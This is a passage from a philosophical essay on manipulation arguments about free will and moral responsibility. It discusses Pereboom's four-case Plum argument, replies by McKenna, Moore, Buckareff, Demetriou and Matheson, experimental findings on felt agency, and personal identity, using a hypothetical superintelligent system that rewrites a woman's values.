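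A defender of Mele's condition can say that Sally isn't responsible and Ernie is, because the psychologists took something from Sally that she already had, while Diana took nothing from Ernie. De Marco and Cyr report that philosophers who take the soft line about some cases often take the hard line about others, and this difference shows how that can be consistent.

The philosopher Patrick Todd thinks opponents of compatibilism try to prove more than they need to when they argue that Ernie is blameless. If Ernie is even somewhat less to blame because of Diana, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary people, then determinism makes everyone somewhat less to blame, which Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that compatibilists can accept it. Similarly, someone might think that Diana makes Ernie's decision a little less his own without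 making it hers.

### Professor Plum in four versions

Derk Pereboom combines these ideas in the most widely discussed argument of this kind. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons while meeting all the main compatibilist conditions. He does not act on an irresistible desire, and the killing is in character. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would have chosen differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different, and he usually follows moral reasons when the selfish ones are weak.

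| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | What changes from the case before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neuroscientists who created him produce his every state, moment by moment, with radio-like technology | |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to be often selfish, but can't control him directly | Time passes between the scientists' work and the killing |
| 3 | His home and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to prevent it | The causes are less strange |
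| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true | The same kind of causation now applies to everything |

Pereboom's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between each case and the next is relevant to responsibility.
3. So Plum isn't responsible in Cases 2 and 3 either.
4. The best explanation is that causes beyond his control determine his decision in all three.
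5. Such causes also determine his decision in Case 4, so he isn't responsible there.
6. In a deterministic world everyone is in Plum's position in Case 4, so compatibilism is false.

Some critics objected that the scientists in Case 1 leave Plum no agency. In Pereboom's later version, the scientists press a button once, just before Plum starts to reason.

Premise 4 may pick out the wrong explanation. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a character in a variation on another of Mele's cases. She is as sweet as Sally was, and psychologists change her overnight in the same way. She dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. The past and the laws of nature leave it open until the last moment whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or pass out. She kills Peter. If she isn't responsible, the reason can't be that something determined her decision. Likewise, few people would think that Ruth's signature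 was her own just because the system's overnight work had left a small chance that she would faint at the table.

### Starting from the ordinary case

In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) accepts Pereboom's claim that the cases don't differ in any relevant way and considers them in the opposite order.

McKenna begins with Case 4 and asks readers to picture Plum fully. Plum may feel terrible remorse about killing White, or ambivalence, or "delicious pride". He resents insults, feels gratitude, and knows what such feelings mean between people. Neither side may assume at the start that such a man is or isn't responsible if determinism is true, because that is what they dispute, so a fair-minded reader will begin undecided. If Case 3 is no different, the reader should be undecided about that as well, and then about Case 2 and Case 1. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear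 that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He thinks this is enough, because Pereboom's argument works only if its first premise is true, while its critics need only cast doubt on that premise.

Pereboom replied that there are two ways of being undecided. A confirmed agnostic believes that no further inquiry could settle the question and will stay undecided in every case back to Case 1. A neutral inquirer hasn't made up her mind but is open to anything that would clarify matters. She may see plainly in Case 1 that Plum isn't responsible, as a sharp X-ray can show what a blurred one didn't, and use that judgment to decide about Case 4.

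McKenna agrees that readers should start as neutral inquirers and that Case 1 gives them some reason to side with Pereboom, but he denies that it gives them enough. He thinks that a full description of Plum's inner life and the lives of real people also clarify matters. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent die slowly during an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She grew up believing that nobody should squander life. She had no more control over this than Plum had over his training in Case 3, but she regards her past as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that people will probably go on thinking of Ann as free and responsible, and that this counts against his view.

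Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and 90% sure of each of the three steps from one case to the next. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all four are right is about 66%, so the reader should be at least that sure that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4. This favours Pereboom but is far from conclusive. If thinking about Ann lowers the reader's confidence about Case 1 to 70%, that minimum falls to 51%, which is about where an undecided reader began.

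McKenna argues that cases like Ann's should count for more than stories about neuroscientists. De Marco and Cyr quote an earlier paper in which he said that people's intuitions developed along with their ordinary practices and will be "indecisive" in very different settings. Superintelligence is such a setting, so there may be equal reason to distrust the intuition that Ruth's decision is no longer her own and any intuition that it still is.

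Ann also had years to grow into her outlook, while Ruth had one night. Nomy Arpaly, whose examples McKenna uses, mentions faster changes, such as a religious conversion or the birth of a child. Mele replies that people who remain free through such changes do so because they can accept or reject them as they happen. McKenna thinks that some changes bypass this ability and that people still hold the changed person responsible. Such changes would be everyday cases like Ruth's, and they are McKenna's best evidence about her, but if Mele is right, there are no such cases.

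### Looking from Plum's side

Sofia Jeppsson supports the hard line with a different argument, which Moore (2024) describes and criticizes in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*. Her example is the Hologram Doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager*. Although viewers know that an engineer programmed him, they forget about the engineer and think about the Doctor's reasons as they watch him face one decision after another. He doesn't strike them as someone who can't be responsible. By contrast, readers know Plum only from a short description in a philosophy paper.

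Jeppsson then imagines that Plum knows he has been manipulated. He might think that whatever he decides will be a sham, but he would still have to choose between killing White and leaving her alone. He would have to consider the reasons for each, and knowing that somebody programmed him would be little help. Jeppsson argues that we should take Plum's perspective when we judge whether he is responsible, and not see him only as the end of a chain of causes.

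Moore answers that both points of view are accurate, so nobody is entitled to attend only to the one that makes Plum look responsible. McKenna would be content with a draw, but Moore thinks a draw still leaves compatibilists worse off than their rivals. People who believe that our decisions are free because nothing determines them can accept everything Plum sees from the inside and deny that, in ordinary life, outside causes settle what a person decides, while compatibilists have to accept both points of view.

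Moore also compares Plum to someone who is hallucinating. Suppose the scientist stimulates Plum's brain so that it seems to Plum that he is walking along a sunny beach, when he is in an operating chair. Nobody would consult Plum's point of view to find out where he is. In another comparison, a bear cub stands up to a wolf and the wolf runs away. The cub feels powerful because it hasn't noticed its mother behind it. Moore thinks we similarly feel free because we can't see what our neurons are doing. He imagines a Plum who can watch his brain and his thoughts together. This Plum notices the scientist's electric jolt, then sees certain brain activity fall as his resolve to kill hardens. To Moore, this Plum doesn't seem responsible.

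The hallucination is a poor analogy for Ruth's case because Plum on the beach has a false belief about where he is, while Ruth need not be wrong about anything. The foundation exists, she does want it to have her house, and she knows she will have to move out. If the system told her what it had done, she would have the information that the man in the operating chair lacks, and she might still want to sign.

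Moore gives a better example in a footnote, in which a woman called Joanne is flirting more than usual and a friend tells her that the alcohol is affecting her. Joanne might well be glad to know, and might go home. So the causes of a person's wishes can also matter to the person deciding, as reasons to trust those wishes less. Jeppsson is right that Plum has to choose, but it doesn't follow that he should ignore how he came to find one option so attractive.

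Moore also describes an actress, Jenni, whom a casting agent will hire only if she sleeps with him. While she deliberates, he slips her a pill that makes her think more about how badly she wants the job, and she agrees. At that moment she meets all the usual structural conditions, but Moore doubts that she has freely consented. This case is even harder for Frankfurt than Sally's because the change is so small, since the pill only strengthened a desire Jenni already had.

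In Moore's last argument, a scientist first puts a device on Plum's arm that makes the arm lift a gun and shoot. Everyone agrees that Plum isn't responsible. The scientist then moves the device to the nerve cells that control the arm and then, one neuron at a time, to the parts of the brain where Plum forms his desires. Moore asks how moving the device by a single neuron could make Plum responsible if he wasn't before.

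Maria Sekatskaya had already built a series of cases that runs in the opposite direction. In the first, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and he does so. In the second, a neuroscientist pretends to be the colleague. In later cases, the neuroscientist instead makes Plum hallucinate the conversation, gives him a false memory of it, or directly produces the desire. If Plum is responsible in the first case, he seems to be responsible in all of them. Moore replies that the real test is whether forces beyond Plum's control completely cause his action. But compatibilists reject that test, so Moore can't use it to decide between the two series.

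Both series rely on each step being too small to matter, and people are right to be wary of such reasoning. Children differ from adults even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult. Pereboom's own argument doesn't have this fault to the same degree, because it has only three steps and he gives a reason for each.

### A new victim for every condition

A compatibilist who gives the soft-line reply needs to find a relevant difference between Sally and everyone else. Opponents have so far answered each proposal with a new case. If the proposed difference is that a manipulator intended the result, they cite Natalie, whom a storm changed. If it is that the victim's character is too new, they cite Ernie and the Plum of Case 2, who have each had their characters for decades. Latham and Tierney suggest that the victim differs because somebody has singled him out, and they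 have since tested this view in experiments. Moore replies by imagining billions of manipulators, each controlling one person.

McKenna expects this to continue. To stop it, he says, a compatibilist would need a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the deterministic causes of a free act, and he can't see one. If the victim in an opponent's example narrowly fails a compatibilist condition, he advises compatibilists to save time by revising the example themselves so that the victim meets it, and then to argue that the victim is responsible.

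With each repair, however, opponents have to make the victim more like an ordinary person, which may also make it less obvious that the victim isn't responsible. Stephen Kearns turned a related thought into a dilemma, which De Marco and Cyr summarise. If the manipulation removes the victim's responsibility, then ordinary people differ from the victim in a relevant way, because nobody has manipulated them. If something else removes it, there should be equally convincing cases without manipulation. Kearns offers some, but the people in them don't seem to lack responsibility.

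### What readers react to

An experiment can test whether the feeling survives the repairs. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, recruited 240 people online and gave them a story based partly on Plum. In the story, Bill hates Mrs. White, thinks clearly about what to do, kills her and fully endorses what he has done. Dr. Z also hates her and plans to raise an orphan who will grow up to want her dead. Half the participants read that Dr. Z carried out the plan on Bill. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs. White entirely by chance.

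When Dr. Z had not raised Bill, 91% of participants agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with 36% when Dr. Z had raised him.

Sripada wanted to know what explained this difference. Pereboom would attribute it to Bill's lack of ultimate control over what he became, while many compatibilists suspect that readers picture the victim as damaged. So participants also rated statements about two kinds of damage. The first was false or missing information, for example that nobody had taught Bill why certain actions are wrong. The second was a conflict between Bill's behaviour and who he really was "deep down inside". Sripada found that 82% of the difference in judgements of free will went together with differences in these ratings. After he controlled for the ratings, the ending people had read made no statistically significant difference to their judgements.

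In a second study, 120 people read the story in which Dr. Z raises Bill, with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and was a person with hopes and dreams like anyone else. This time 66% said he acted of his own free will, well above the earlier 36% but still significantly below 91%. Average agreement with the statements about false or missing information fell from 63% to 30%.

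When the case was corrected, most readers said that Bill acted freely, even though Dr. Z had designed his upbringing just as before. This is roughly the result McKenna should hope for. Sripada concludes that people's judgements about manipulation track the capacities that compatibilists care about, and that historical conditions are unnecessary.

The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because some of the statements about Bill's deeper self mention Dr. Z. One includes the words "Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People who had just read that Dr. Z never touched Bill would reject this whatever they thought about damaged capacities. Pereboom could say that those who accepted it were reporting that Bill wasn't the ultimate source of his action, which is Pereboom's own explanation. The ratings may also depend on the verdict, since someone who has already decided that Bill isn't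 free may for that reason agree that the real Bill didn't want to kill anyone.

The second study avoids part of this problem, since Sripada altered the description of Bill himself and the verdicts changed. But he compared its participants with those of the first study instead of randomly assigning everyone within a single experiment.

Bill also resembles the Plum of Case 3 much more than he resembles Ruth. Dr. Z took Bill as an infant, before he had any settled values, whereas the system replaced values that Ruth had held for most of her life. If Sripada is right, people who deny that Ruth owns her decision may be imagining that her old attachment survives underneath. Telling them firmly that nothing of it is left should make more of them say that the decision is hers. If Mele is right about what people care about, telling them this should make no difference or have the opposite effect, because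 it describes a more complete loss. Sripada's experiments don't decide between these predictions.

### The price of keeping the decision hers

Frankfurt gives the most direct support to the claim that ownership survives overriding, but ownership is then worth little to Ruth. Suppose the system rewrites everyone in her street on the same night, and in the morning each of them wholeheartedly signs away a house. On Frankfurt's account, each person owns that decision. Ownership may even have increased since the day before, when several of the neighbours had mixed feelings about their houses.

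McKenna's reversal is easier to accept but establishes less. It leaves open whether a manipulated person is responsible, so in Ruth's case it shows only that nobody has proved the decision isn't hers. De Marco and Cyr mention compatibilists who prefer a middle verdict, and Cyr has argued elsewhere that some victims of manipulation are responsible to a lesser degree. Montminy and Tinney think Plum is less to blame than an ordinary killer because doing the right thing was harder for him. They point out that he refrains in only a small proportion of similar situations where he could kill someone for gain. A similar verdict might suit Ruth, since by breakfast she keeps the house in few of the ways the morning could go. But how rarely a person would decide otherwise is a poor guide to whether the decision is her own. A woman who had wanted all her life to give her house to the foundation would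 also sign on almost any morning, and nobody would think that this made the decision less her own.

Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, and Mele's, better separate the two stages of Ruth's story. During the weeks of reading, she used her own long-standing way of deciding and the system had to work through it, but overnight the system bypassed it. This difference supports Nesov's first claim about the reading. It also supports the verdict most damaging to his position, that Ruth makes a decision at breakfast but it isn't her own.

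These historical conditions also protect her less than they seem to. If the system had designed Ruth before she was born so that she would one day sign, she would be in Ernie's position and the decision would be hers. The decision may also be hers if the system starts when she is forty and takes thirty years. It could send her one honest article a month, let her think each one over, and never change anything in her that she hadn't first considered and accepted. By seventy she might have the same devotion to the foundation that the faster system installed in a night, and neither Mele nor Fischer and Ravizza would have an obvious reason to say that it wasn't her own.

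## Whether an overridden person acts at all

Frankfurt, Mele and Fischer disagree about whether Ruth's decision is her own, but they all assume that she makes one. Nesov's phrase "no longer present" could mean that she makes no decision at all. Her body is at the table, thoughts about the house pass through her mind, and her hand writes her signature, but these might be things that happen to her, like a sneeze, rather than things she does.

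This reading would help Nesov answer the charge that his second claim is true by definition. Whether Ruth is acting depends on how her thoughts and movements come about, and someone could investigate that without first settling whose decision it is.

The reading fits best if the system is more intrusive than it has been so far. Suppose it leaves Ruth's values alone overnight and instead acts directly on her brain while she is making up her mind.

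### Caused in the wrong way

According to the causal theory of action, which philosophers often call the standard story, something a person does is an intentional action if suitable mental states explain it and cause it in the right way. For example, Ruth reaches for her cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it.

The theory needs the words "in the right way" because of cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this causal deviance. Most defenders of the theory respond by requiring that an intention guide the movement as it happens, not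 just start it.

In Christopher Peacocke's 1979 example, a neurophysiologist can read Peacocke's intentions from his brain, and decides on one occasion to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. If Peacocke intends to raise his arm, the arm goes up, but many philosophers deny that Peacocke raises it. John Bishop's explanation is that the movement is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist has adopted a general policy of doing whatever Peacocke intends. Bishop coined "heteromesial" for causal paths that run from one person's intention to the matching behaviour through someone else's intentional actions. Myles Brand thinks all such paths destroy the first person's agency, while Bishop thinks some don't.

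Nesov extends the first claim to a superintelligence that carries out a person's actions without the person knowing, which is what the neurophysiologist does in Peacocke's example. If Bishop is right, the person doesn't perform those actions. But the example doesn't refute Nesov's claim about decisions, because Peacocke had already formed his intention when the neurophysiologist stepped in. To take away Ruth's decision, the interference would have to come while she is making up her mind.

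### Deciding through someone else's intention

Buckareff argues that direct manipulation interferes at this point. He uses Pereboom's revised Case 1, in which neuroscientists press a button once to strengthen Plum's self-interested reasoning, ensuring that he makes a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, to kill White. Buckareff also supposes that Plum already wants to kill White, doubts whether his reasons favour it on the whole, and intends to make up his mind.

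The argument then has four steps:

1. A person doesn't exercise intentional agency if the path from their intention to the result runs through the intention of a second agent who has the power to guarantee that result.
2. Plum intends to make up his mind. The neuroscientists know this, intend him to settle on killing White, and act on his brain to guarantee it.
3. So Plum doesn't exercise intentional agency in coming to intend the killing, and it is a mistake to say that he decides on it.
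4. In an ordinary deterministic life, no second agent stands on the path, so the Plum of Case 4 does decide.

This rests on a theory that sets two conditions for an exercise of agency. It must begin with an intention that the person forms in response to reasons, and the person must then guide the process until they have carried the intention out. Plum meets the first condition, because the intention to make up his mind was his, but he fails the second. Buckareff classifies causal processes by the powers at work in them. If someone swallows poison and then an antidote, what happens in their body is no longer a poisoning. Similarly, he thinks Plum's deliberation is no longer an exercise of Plum's agency once the neuroscientists' powers are at work in it.

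One objection is that the neurophysiologist wants the same thing as Peacocke, while the neuroscientists want something more specific than Plum does. Buckareff answers with a case in which Maria intends to give money to Oxfam. Mary, a neuroscientist, intends Maria to give to some famine charity or other, and intervenes to make sure that she does. Although their intentions differ, the money reaches Oxfam by way of Mary's intention, and Buckareff counts this as the same kind of deviance.

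Another objection is that a path through a foreign object can be harmless. For example, a device might replace damaged tissue in Plum's brain and let him make decisions again. Buckareff agrees that Plum would be an agent, because the device has no aims and works as a part of him. He allows that neuroscientists who had pledged to help Plum achieve whatever he wanted would be like this device, though they would share responsibility for the killing. A computer that pursued its designer's goal would be different, because the designer's intentions would be carried out through it. So his argument could apply to the system controlling Ruth even if it has no intentions of its own, as long as it carries out somebody's intentions.

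It is less clear which feature of the neuroscientists stops Plum from exercising agency. Buckareff often points to their power to guarantee the outcome. But he also holds that Plum would still not be exercising agency if the button only made the decision more likely, because the neuroscientists' powers would still be at work. That reasoning seems to cover a good deal of ordinary influence. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) mentions prisons that paint their walls pink to make inmates less aggressive. Suppose the paint works, which is open to doubt. A prisoner in a pink cell thinks about a quarrel, finds that he is less angry than he expected, and decides to let it drop. The governor's intention helped cause this decision, and the prisoner knows nothing about it. Yet few people would deny that he made a decision.

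Buckareff could reply that the prisoner is responding to his surroundings. He says something similar about two of Pereboom's comparisons. Hearing that the home team has lost can make people more selfish, and winning a prize can make them more generous, but in both cases they still act. Buckareff accepts this and points out that nobody produced the bad news to bring about a particular decision.

But the system could arrange for Ruth to win a hamper in a raffle on the morning the foundation calls, knowing that the win will make her generous enough to sign. If that removes her agency, so did every letter it chose to send her, and the argument applies to far more than the direct manipulation Buckareff limits it to. If she keeps her agency, then another agent's intention and foreknowledge aren't enough to destroy it, and the damage must come from what happens when someone acts directly on a brain.

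### Who produces the next thought

In Pereboom's original Case 1, neuroscientists produce Plum's every state, yet he is also supposed to regulate his own behaviour. These descriptions are in tension, so Demetriou, who also publishes as Kristin Mickelson, examines how the neuroscientists' signals could combine with Plum's states.

| How the causes combine | Does Plum control his reasoning? | What follows at first sight |
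|---|---|---|
| His states and their signals would each be enough alone | Yes, he would have killed White anyway | He can be responsible |
| They relay each signal as his brain would have done | Yes | He can be responsible |
| They relay different signals | No | He can't regulate his behaviour, so he isn't responsible |
| Both are needed, and he does what he would have done anyway | Yes | He can be responsible |
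| Both are needed, and he does something different | No | He can't regulate his behaviour, so he isn't responsible |

Pereboom's Plum case does not show that determinism would excuse ordinary people. If Plum keeps control, nothing excuses him. If he loses the control that ordinary people in a deterministic world still have, his case differs from theirs.

Demetriou then takes back some of the lenient verdicts. In an ordinary brain each state helps to cause the next, but in Plum's the neuroscientists produce each state separately, much as the figure in a flick-book seems to run although no drawing causes the next. Plum would still not be an agent if the neuroscientists happened to choose exactly the states his brain would have reached without them, because they would be choosing for their own reasons and his thoughts would still not cause his later ones. Two people could therefore have the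 same thoughts in the same order, though only one would be an agent.

She makes an exception for cases where Plum's own states cause the neuroscientists to press their buttons. The neuroscientists would then be an odd extra link in his thinking, and he would still be an agent.

Demetriou calls the harmful kind of control "suppressive". It requires manipulators, or a program they have installed, to keep producing the victim's states. She admits that her argument doesn't apply to cases in which someone creates a person and then leaves them alone.

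It doesn't apply to Ruth after the overnight change either. At breakfast, her devotion to the foundation makes her wonder what it would do with the house. That reminds her of the foundation's annual report, which leads her to look for a pen. Because each thought helps produce the next, Ruth is acting by Demetriou's test, regardless of where her devotion came from.

### Neuroscientists who only help things along

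Matheson is also a compatibilist, but he thinks Demetriou's dilemma has a gap. A brain state never produces the next one on its own, because the outside world always supplies part of the cause. A hungry man looks in the fridge, sees a cake and decides to eat it. Without the cake he would have decided something else, but nobody takes this to mean that he isn't an agent.

The neuroscientists could likewise supply only part of the cause. In Matheson's version, their first intervention starts Plum reasoning selfishly. They then watch his brain and add only what each thought needs to lead to the next one they want. He compares them to a friend who keeps badgering us after we have agreed to do something, because she can see that we might change our minds. Plum's thoughts now cause one another, so he is no longer like the figure in the flick-book.

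The first intervention still interrupts what Plum was thinking about. Matheson replies that everyone's thinking gets interrupted. Someone puzzling over a philosophical argument might hear his window being smashed, forget the puzzle and start to wonder about burglars, but he is still an agent. If the objection is that the neuroscientists' signal arrives inside the skull, the neuroscientists could instead use a poison to start the selfish reasoning and sounds too low to hear to keep it going.

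Demetriou considered whether information about Plum's brain might reach the neuroscientists and affect what they do. She thought this made no difference, because Plum's states don't by themselves force the neuroscientists to press a particular button, and the neuroscientists are free to choose for their own reasons. Matheson answers that a compatibilist can't rely on this argument. If the neuroscientists' freedom is compatible with determinism, Plum's states may well be part of what necessitates their choices. If it isn't, the compatibilist has conceded that the neuroscientists have a better kind of freedom than the kind compatibilists defend.

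Matheson is probably right that Plum acts in this version, but his comparisons involve weaker interference than Plum faces. One smashed window interrupts a train of thought, but if a window smashed every second, no train of thought could form. The badgering friend may also fail, while the neuroscientists will add whatever is needed to succeed.

Suppose Ruth deliberates in forty steps on each of three mornings and signs each time. The system has a target thought for every step. On the first morning, her thinking matches the targets without help, so the system only watches. On the second, she remembers at three steps that her niece is coming for the summer, and the system corrects each step by making the thought fade. On the third, the system produces all forty thoughts itself.

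On the morning without corrections, Ruth's reasoning leads her to sign, though the system would have stepped in to make her sign if she had started to reason differently. When Nesov's critics or defenders say that an overridden person's reasoning makes no difference, they could mean that it does nothing to produce the result, or that other reasoning wouldn't have changed the result. A person stops acting only if their reasoning does nothing to produce the result. Ruth did all the deciding herself that morning, even though the system would have blocked any other outcome.

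The morning with three corrections is harder to describe. Ruth weighs the roof and the stairs, but never gets to weigh her niece's visit. It would be strange to say that nobody decided, but she hasn't decided the way she would have if left alone. Agency of this kind seems to come in degrees, and any exact cutoff, such as the nineteenth correction, would be arbitrary.

### One press of the button

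Pereboom adopted the single button press in response to Demetriou. Matheson thinks the change was unnecessary and weakened the argument. The revised Plum is often selfish without the button, and on another day a motivational poster telling him to "just do it" might have had the same effect. Matheson sees little in this case to excuse Plum, but he can't bring himself to hold the original Plum responsible.

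Buckareff thinks a single press is enough to remove Plum's agency. He says any feedback in the process loops back to the neuroscientists. That is a fair description of Matheson's version, where they keep watching and correcting. But after a single press, they could leave. Plum then thinks about White by himself, and Pereboom stipulates that Plum's reasoning still responds to reasons. If Plum learned that White was about to emigrate, he might see less to gain from killing her and leave her alone.

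Buckareff's argument also has a problem with timing. It needs a causal path that starts from Plum's intention to make up his mind and passes through the neuroscientists, so they must press the button after he has formed that intention. Suppose they press it a minute earlier, before he has thought of deciding anything. His intention then comes after their intervention, so no path from it runs through them. If the button has the same effect on the deliberation that follows, it is hard to believe that he decides in one case and not in the other.

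Whether Plum is still an agent depends on whether his thoughts help to produce the ones that follow. One press of the button before he deliberates probably doesn't stop him being one if it only makes selfish reasons weigh more. A different button might, if it started a fixed sequence of forty thoughts, each occurring on schedule whatever had come before it. That would be the flick-book case again, even though the neuroscientists had pressed only once.

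The revised case may still show that Plum's decision isn't his own. Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer now accepts that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, where the manipulation is direct and immediate, but thinks that he can be responsible in Case 2, where it happens only at the start of his life. This reverses Fischer's earlier verdict on Case 1. Fischer now says that Plum isn't responsible in that case because the mechanism behind his decision isn't his own. Someone can accept this explanation and still hold that Plum decides, so Nesov can't use it to show that Plum is absent without going back to the question of ownership.

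### The Devil and the neurologist

Frankfurt had made a similar distinction in his 1975 essay "Three Concepts of Free Action". *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) quotes the essay's suggestion that a desire can be so alien to someone that he is moved "passively" by a force for which he isn't morally responsible. Frankfurt was thinking of people who act against their own will, such as an addict whose craving defeats her efforts to resist it.

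In the same essay, Frankfurt considers two ways a manipulator, who might be the Devil or a neurologist, could work. The manipulator might control his subject continuously, like a puppet, so that each of the subject's mental and physical states results from a separate intervention. Frankfurt holds that such a subject isn't a person at all, because nothing within him connects one part of his history to another. Or the manipulator might give the subject a stable character and then change it rarely or never. The subject would respond to the world from that character, and Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that such a subject could be a person and morally responsible for what he does. As Cyr notes, Frankfurt had already allowed in 1971 that some other agency might be responsible for a person's having free will.

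Talbert agrees with Frankfurt about manipulated people but prefers to ask whether the person took a desire as a reason to act. Most people who give in to a desire they disapprove of have taken it as a reason. Someone who neglects a promise for a trivial hobby may wish the hobby tempted him less, but he was still the one who gave in. Gary Watson describes such people as seduced more than overpowered by their desires. Ruth acts at breakfast by this measure, since she treats her devotion to the foundation as a reason to sign. If the system produces each of her thoughts separately, she may think that the foundation deserves the house, but that thought isn't what leads her to pick up the pen.

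Frankfurt's verdict on the puppet seems too strong if the control is brief. Suppose the system produces Ruth's thoughts for the ninety seconds in which she seems to decide, then stops. It would be odd to say that no person sat at the table during that time. It is more plausible that Ruth was there throughout but wasn't deciding, just as she would be there but not acting during a seizure. Buckareff's conclusion is closer to this, because he denies that Plum exercises agency in one particular process but doesn't deny that Plum is a person.

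Frankfurt doesn't specify how often a manipulator can change someone's character before the person stops acting, and there may be no exact limit. If the system gave Ruth new values every night, she could still make decisions each day, though she would have trouble continuing a project from one day to the next. If it did so every few seconds, she couldn't finish adding up the cost of the roof.

In the puppet case, Nesov can explain why the person isn't there to decide without assuming anything about who owns the decision. But by both Frankfurt's distinction and Demetriou's test, Ruth still acts after the overnight change. A system that needed only her signature would also have little reason to produce her thoughts one by one, since it could change what she cares about and leave the rest of the thinking to her.

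### Whether she could tell

Ruth might feel certain that she made the decision, but if the system produces her thoughts one at a time, it can produce that feeling too. Demetriou's argument implies this, since her two Plums have the same experiences and only one of them is an agent. Experiments with real people have used far weaker control, but they give some reason to distrust the feeling.

A person's feeling that they did not act is sometimes accurate. During surgery on awake patients, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield touched the surface of their brains with an electrode. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalled that when he made a patient's hand move this way and asked about it, the patient would say, "I didn't do that. You did." He also reported finding no place in the cortex where stimulation made a patient decide something. These are a surgeon's observations, not a controlled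 experiment, and the patients knew what he was doing. They show that stimulating the brain can move a person's hand without making the person feel that they moved it, but not what would happen if someone interfered with the choice itself.

In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, patients reported wanting to move a limb or their lips. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move, but they firmly denied having done so.

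An experiment that stimulated the brains of seven surgical patients shows that people can feel they have acted when they haven't moved, and can move without any sense of acting. The group was small, and the stimulation produced an urge, which can contribute to a decision but is not yet one. Someone who suddenly wants to lick her lips can still consider whether to do it.

In a 1992 experiment, Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues tried to influence whether people extended their left or right index finger. Participants chose a finger when they heard the click of a magnetic coil, which also stimulated the brain. Stimulating the motor area on one side made them choose the opposite hand more often, but only when they responded within about 200 milliseconds. They didn't notice any influence on their choices. If the result is sound, a person can feel that a choice was free while somebody else is influencing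 it. A later study by Sohn and colleagues (2003) failed to find the bias, although Mark Hallett had worked on both experiments. Even the original effect disappeared when people took longer to respond, so the experiment doesn't show that slower decisions can be influenced this way.

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues did not interfere with people's choices but sometimes changed what they received. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People detected no more than 26% of these switches. Many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some mentioned details that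 only that face had.

The researchers call this choice blindness. It is little evidence about who made the choice, because the participants had chosen freely before the switch, but it does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how someone decided. If Ruth tells the foundation exactly why she signed, she might have put that account together afterwards, and the same could be true even if no system had influenced her. The participants had little at stake, though. Ruth would presumably notice if she had decided to keep her house and was then told she had given it away.

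None of these researchers controlled a whole deliberation, in which a person raises considerations, compares them and reaches a decision over several minutes. So nobody knows from experiment what that would feel like to the person, or whether it would feel unusual. Asking her afterwards would help only if the controller had stopped controlling her before she answered.

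## Whether manipulation can replace the person

Someone in Ruth's kitchen makes a decision at breakfast. If that person isn't Ruth, Nesov could still be right that Ruth is "no longer present." On this reading, the system ended Ruth's existence overnight and left a different person in her place.

People often talk this way without meaning it literally. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues give the example of a friend who comes back from a life-changing semester abroad and is "not the same person I used to know". They contrast her with identical twins met on consecutive days. The twins are numerically different, meaning there are two of them, while the friend is numerically the same and only her character has changed. If Ruth is like the friend, she is still there to decide. The decision can be someone else's only if Ruth and the woman at breakfast are two people, as the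 twins are.

### Connections and chains

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time. Eric Olson defends the biological account, on which a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal does. The same animal went to bed and got up in Ruth's house, so on this account no change to her values could have replaced her. Anyone who thinks the system replaced Ruth needs a psychological account of identity.

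The best-known one comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. It starts from direct connections between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or still having a belief or a trait. Matheson (2023), in *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, summarises how Parfit builds on these:

1. Two people at different times are strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as hold, from one day to the next, in an ordinary life.
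2. They are psychologically continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections links them.
3. They are the same person if they are continuous and nobody else is continuous with the earlier one in the same way.

In *Compatibilism and personal identity*, Matheson (2013) imagines Clive, a man from an island where people commonly live for over 1,000 years and keep forgetting their past selves. If Clive loses 1% of his remaining connections to his youth each year, he is always strongly connected to the man he was a year earlier. He has about half of his youthful connections left after 69 years, and about one in 20,000 by the age of 1,000. The chain of strong connections never breaks, so old Clive is the same person as young Clive, though they have practically nothing in common.

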